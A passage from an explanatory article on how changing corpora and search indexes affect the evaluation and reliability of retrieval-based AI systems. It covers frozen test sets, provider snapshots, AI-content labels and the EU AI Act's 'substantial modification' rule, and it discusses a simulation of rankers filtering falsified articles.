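A frozen collection becomes less realistic over time. *CORE*, from November 2026, tests its agents on BrowseComp-Plus and on a copy of Wikipedia from 1 November 2023. Testing two agents on the same three-year-old copy allows a fair comparison, but it doesn't show how well either handles recent changes.

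A collection built around its own questions can also be too easy to search. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues therefore used a corpus assembled for another purpose and about 5,500 times as large. Their final set of 423 questions includes only 80 of the 830 from BrowseComp-Plus. GPT-6.1 Sol answered 389 of the 423 correctly with search, but it also answered 334 correctly without any documents, so a high score on such a test partly reflects what the model already knows. Each score comes from a single run.

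*Do Data Agents Need Semantic Metadata?* (2026) used Google's live indexes because a static collection would have missed newly published data. Operators can use both, answering users from the live index and testing on a frozen copy that they update on a schedule.

Holding back every update for testing delays corrections. If the tests take a day, employees get the old leave policy for an extra day. For something urgent, such as a withdrawn safety instruction, the operator can remove the old document immediately and run the tests afterwards.

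### What search providers can do

A search provider could announce the date and scope of each change to its model, index or ranking, as Google already does for its largest ranking updates. Operators could then rerun their test questions on the day of a change instead of guessing at the cause weeks later. An announcement wouldn't show which answers had changed, though, and too much detail would help people who try to manipulate the rankings.

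A more useful measure would be to let customers keep using a dated snapshot of the index for a few months, as AI companies often do with older models. Customers could then test the next version before switching. The provider would have to store and run several indexes at once, and customers who stayed on an old one would get outdated answers.

Providers can also pass on provenance labels, which identify text as AI-generated. An operator could use them to exclude such text or limit its share of the top-k. Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires AI providers to mark AI-generated content in a machine-readable, detectable way. The transparency duties begin on 2 August 2026, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission opens consultation on draft guidelines for AI transparency obligations*. The Commission approved the content of its guidelines for these duties on 20 July (European Commission, *Approval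 of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission*, 2026).

Labels will miss a lot of AI-generated text. A mark in a file's metadata disappears when someone copies the words into a new page, and most pages from before the rule have no mark. A label also doesn't show whether the text is correct. Yu and colleagues also note that watermarks work on single documents and don't fully address how rankings change as AI-generated documents accumulate.

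### Whether EU law treats a corpus change as a modification

Article 3(23) of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, defines a "substantial modification" as a change to an AI system after its release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. The change must also affect the system's compliance with those requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed it. The definition doesn't explicitly include or exclude changes to documents, indexes or retrieval.

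The Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on applying the rules about substantial modification, according to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 96*. EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, which appears to repost a Commission statement, also lists these guidelines. Neither text addresses corpus updates.

The classification could greatly affect a company's legal duties. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026), an organisation that makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system it did not build can become responsible for the provider's duties, including risk management and technical documentation. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* reports that the high-risk duties apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as employment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products.

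### Whether ordinary engineering is enough

Software teams depend on code that other people change, and they manage this by recording which version they use, testing updates and monitoring the result. Ning and Li recommend much the same for a corpus, arguing that old and new snapshots deserve the same scrutiny as two versions of a model. Microsoft describes vector drift as an expected feature of RAG systems and argues that teams can keep retrieval reliable by managing their embeddings, passages and monitoring. Microsoft sells the search service it recommends for this. Neither source claims that such measures would protect the web as a whole.

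Yu and colleagues see a structural risk to every system that draws on the same web. They argue that the system in their simulation was brittle, despite its stable accuracy, because it had lost most of its grounding in human writing.

Shared sources can also make different systems wrong in the same way. Suppose two companies' assistants each answer 10% of questions incorrectly. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on only 1% of questions, and the two disagree on at least 18%, which can alert a careful user. If both rely on the same faulty pages, they can be wrong on the same 10% and never disagree. Each company would measure 90% accuracy in both cases.

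The two papers don't respond to each other, but each contains material for answering the other. Someone who favours ordinary engineering could reply that operators can monitor more than accuracy. They can track the AI-generated share of their evidence, as Yu and colleagues did, and count the separate publishers that supply the evidence. Yu and colleagues' language-model ranker also kept almost all the deliberately falsified articles out of the top ten, and the filters they propose are ordinary engineering too.

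Yu and colleagues think cost often makes it impractical for a large search system to rely entirely on language-model rankers. Their ranker also did little against the other set of articles, which were well written and often correct. A filter that checks pages one at a time could approve them all and still leave the top-k without an independent source. Counting publishers doesn't solve this, because eight websites can publish versions of the same model's answer. Comparing snapshots doesn't solve it either, because an error present in both produces no flip.

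Errors on the web are harder to fix than errors in software. A faulty code library can affect thousands of products, but it has a version number and usually someone who can release a fix. Web pages have many owners, and a false claim can survive on other sites after its source corrects it.

Ordinary engineering works well for a private document store, where the operator can inspect and reverse nearly every change. On the open web, Yu and colleagues are right that an operator's accuracy score can't reveal errors its system shares with others. Their evidence comes from one simulated pipeline built on models from a single family, so it is less clear how common those errors are. To find out, someone would have to put the same questions to several companies' systems, save the text each one retrieved, and check how often their wrong answers came from the same pages. One operator's logs are not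 enough for this, but a regulator could collect logs from several operators, or a group of operators could pool their own.
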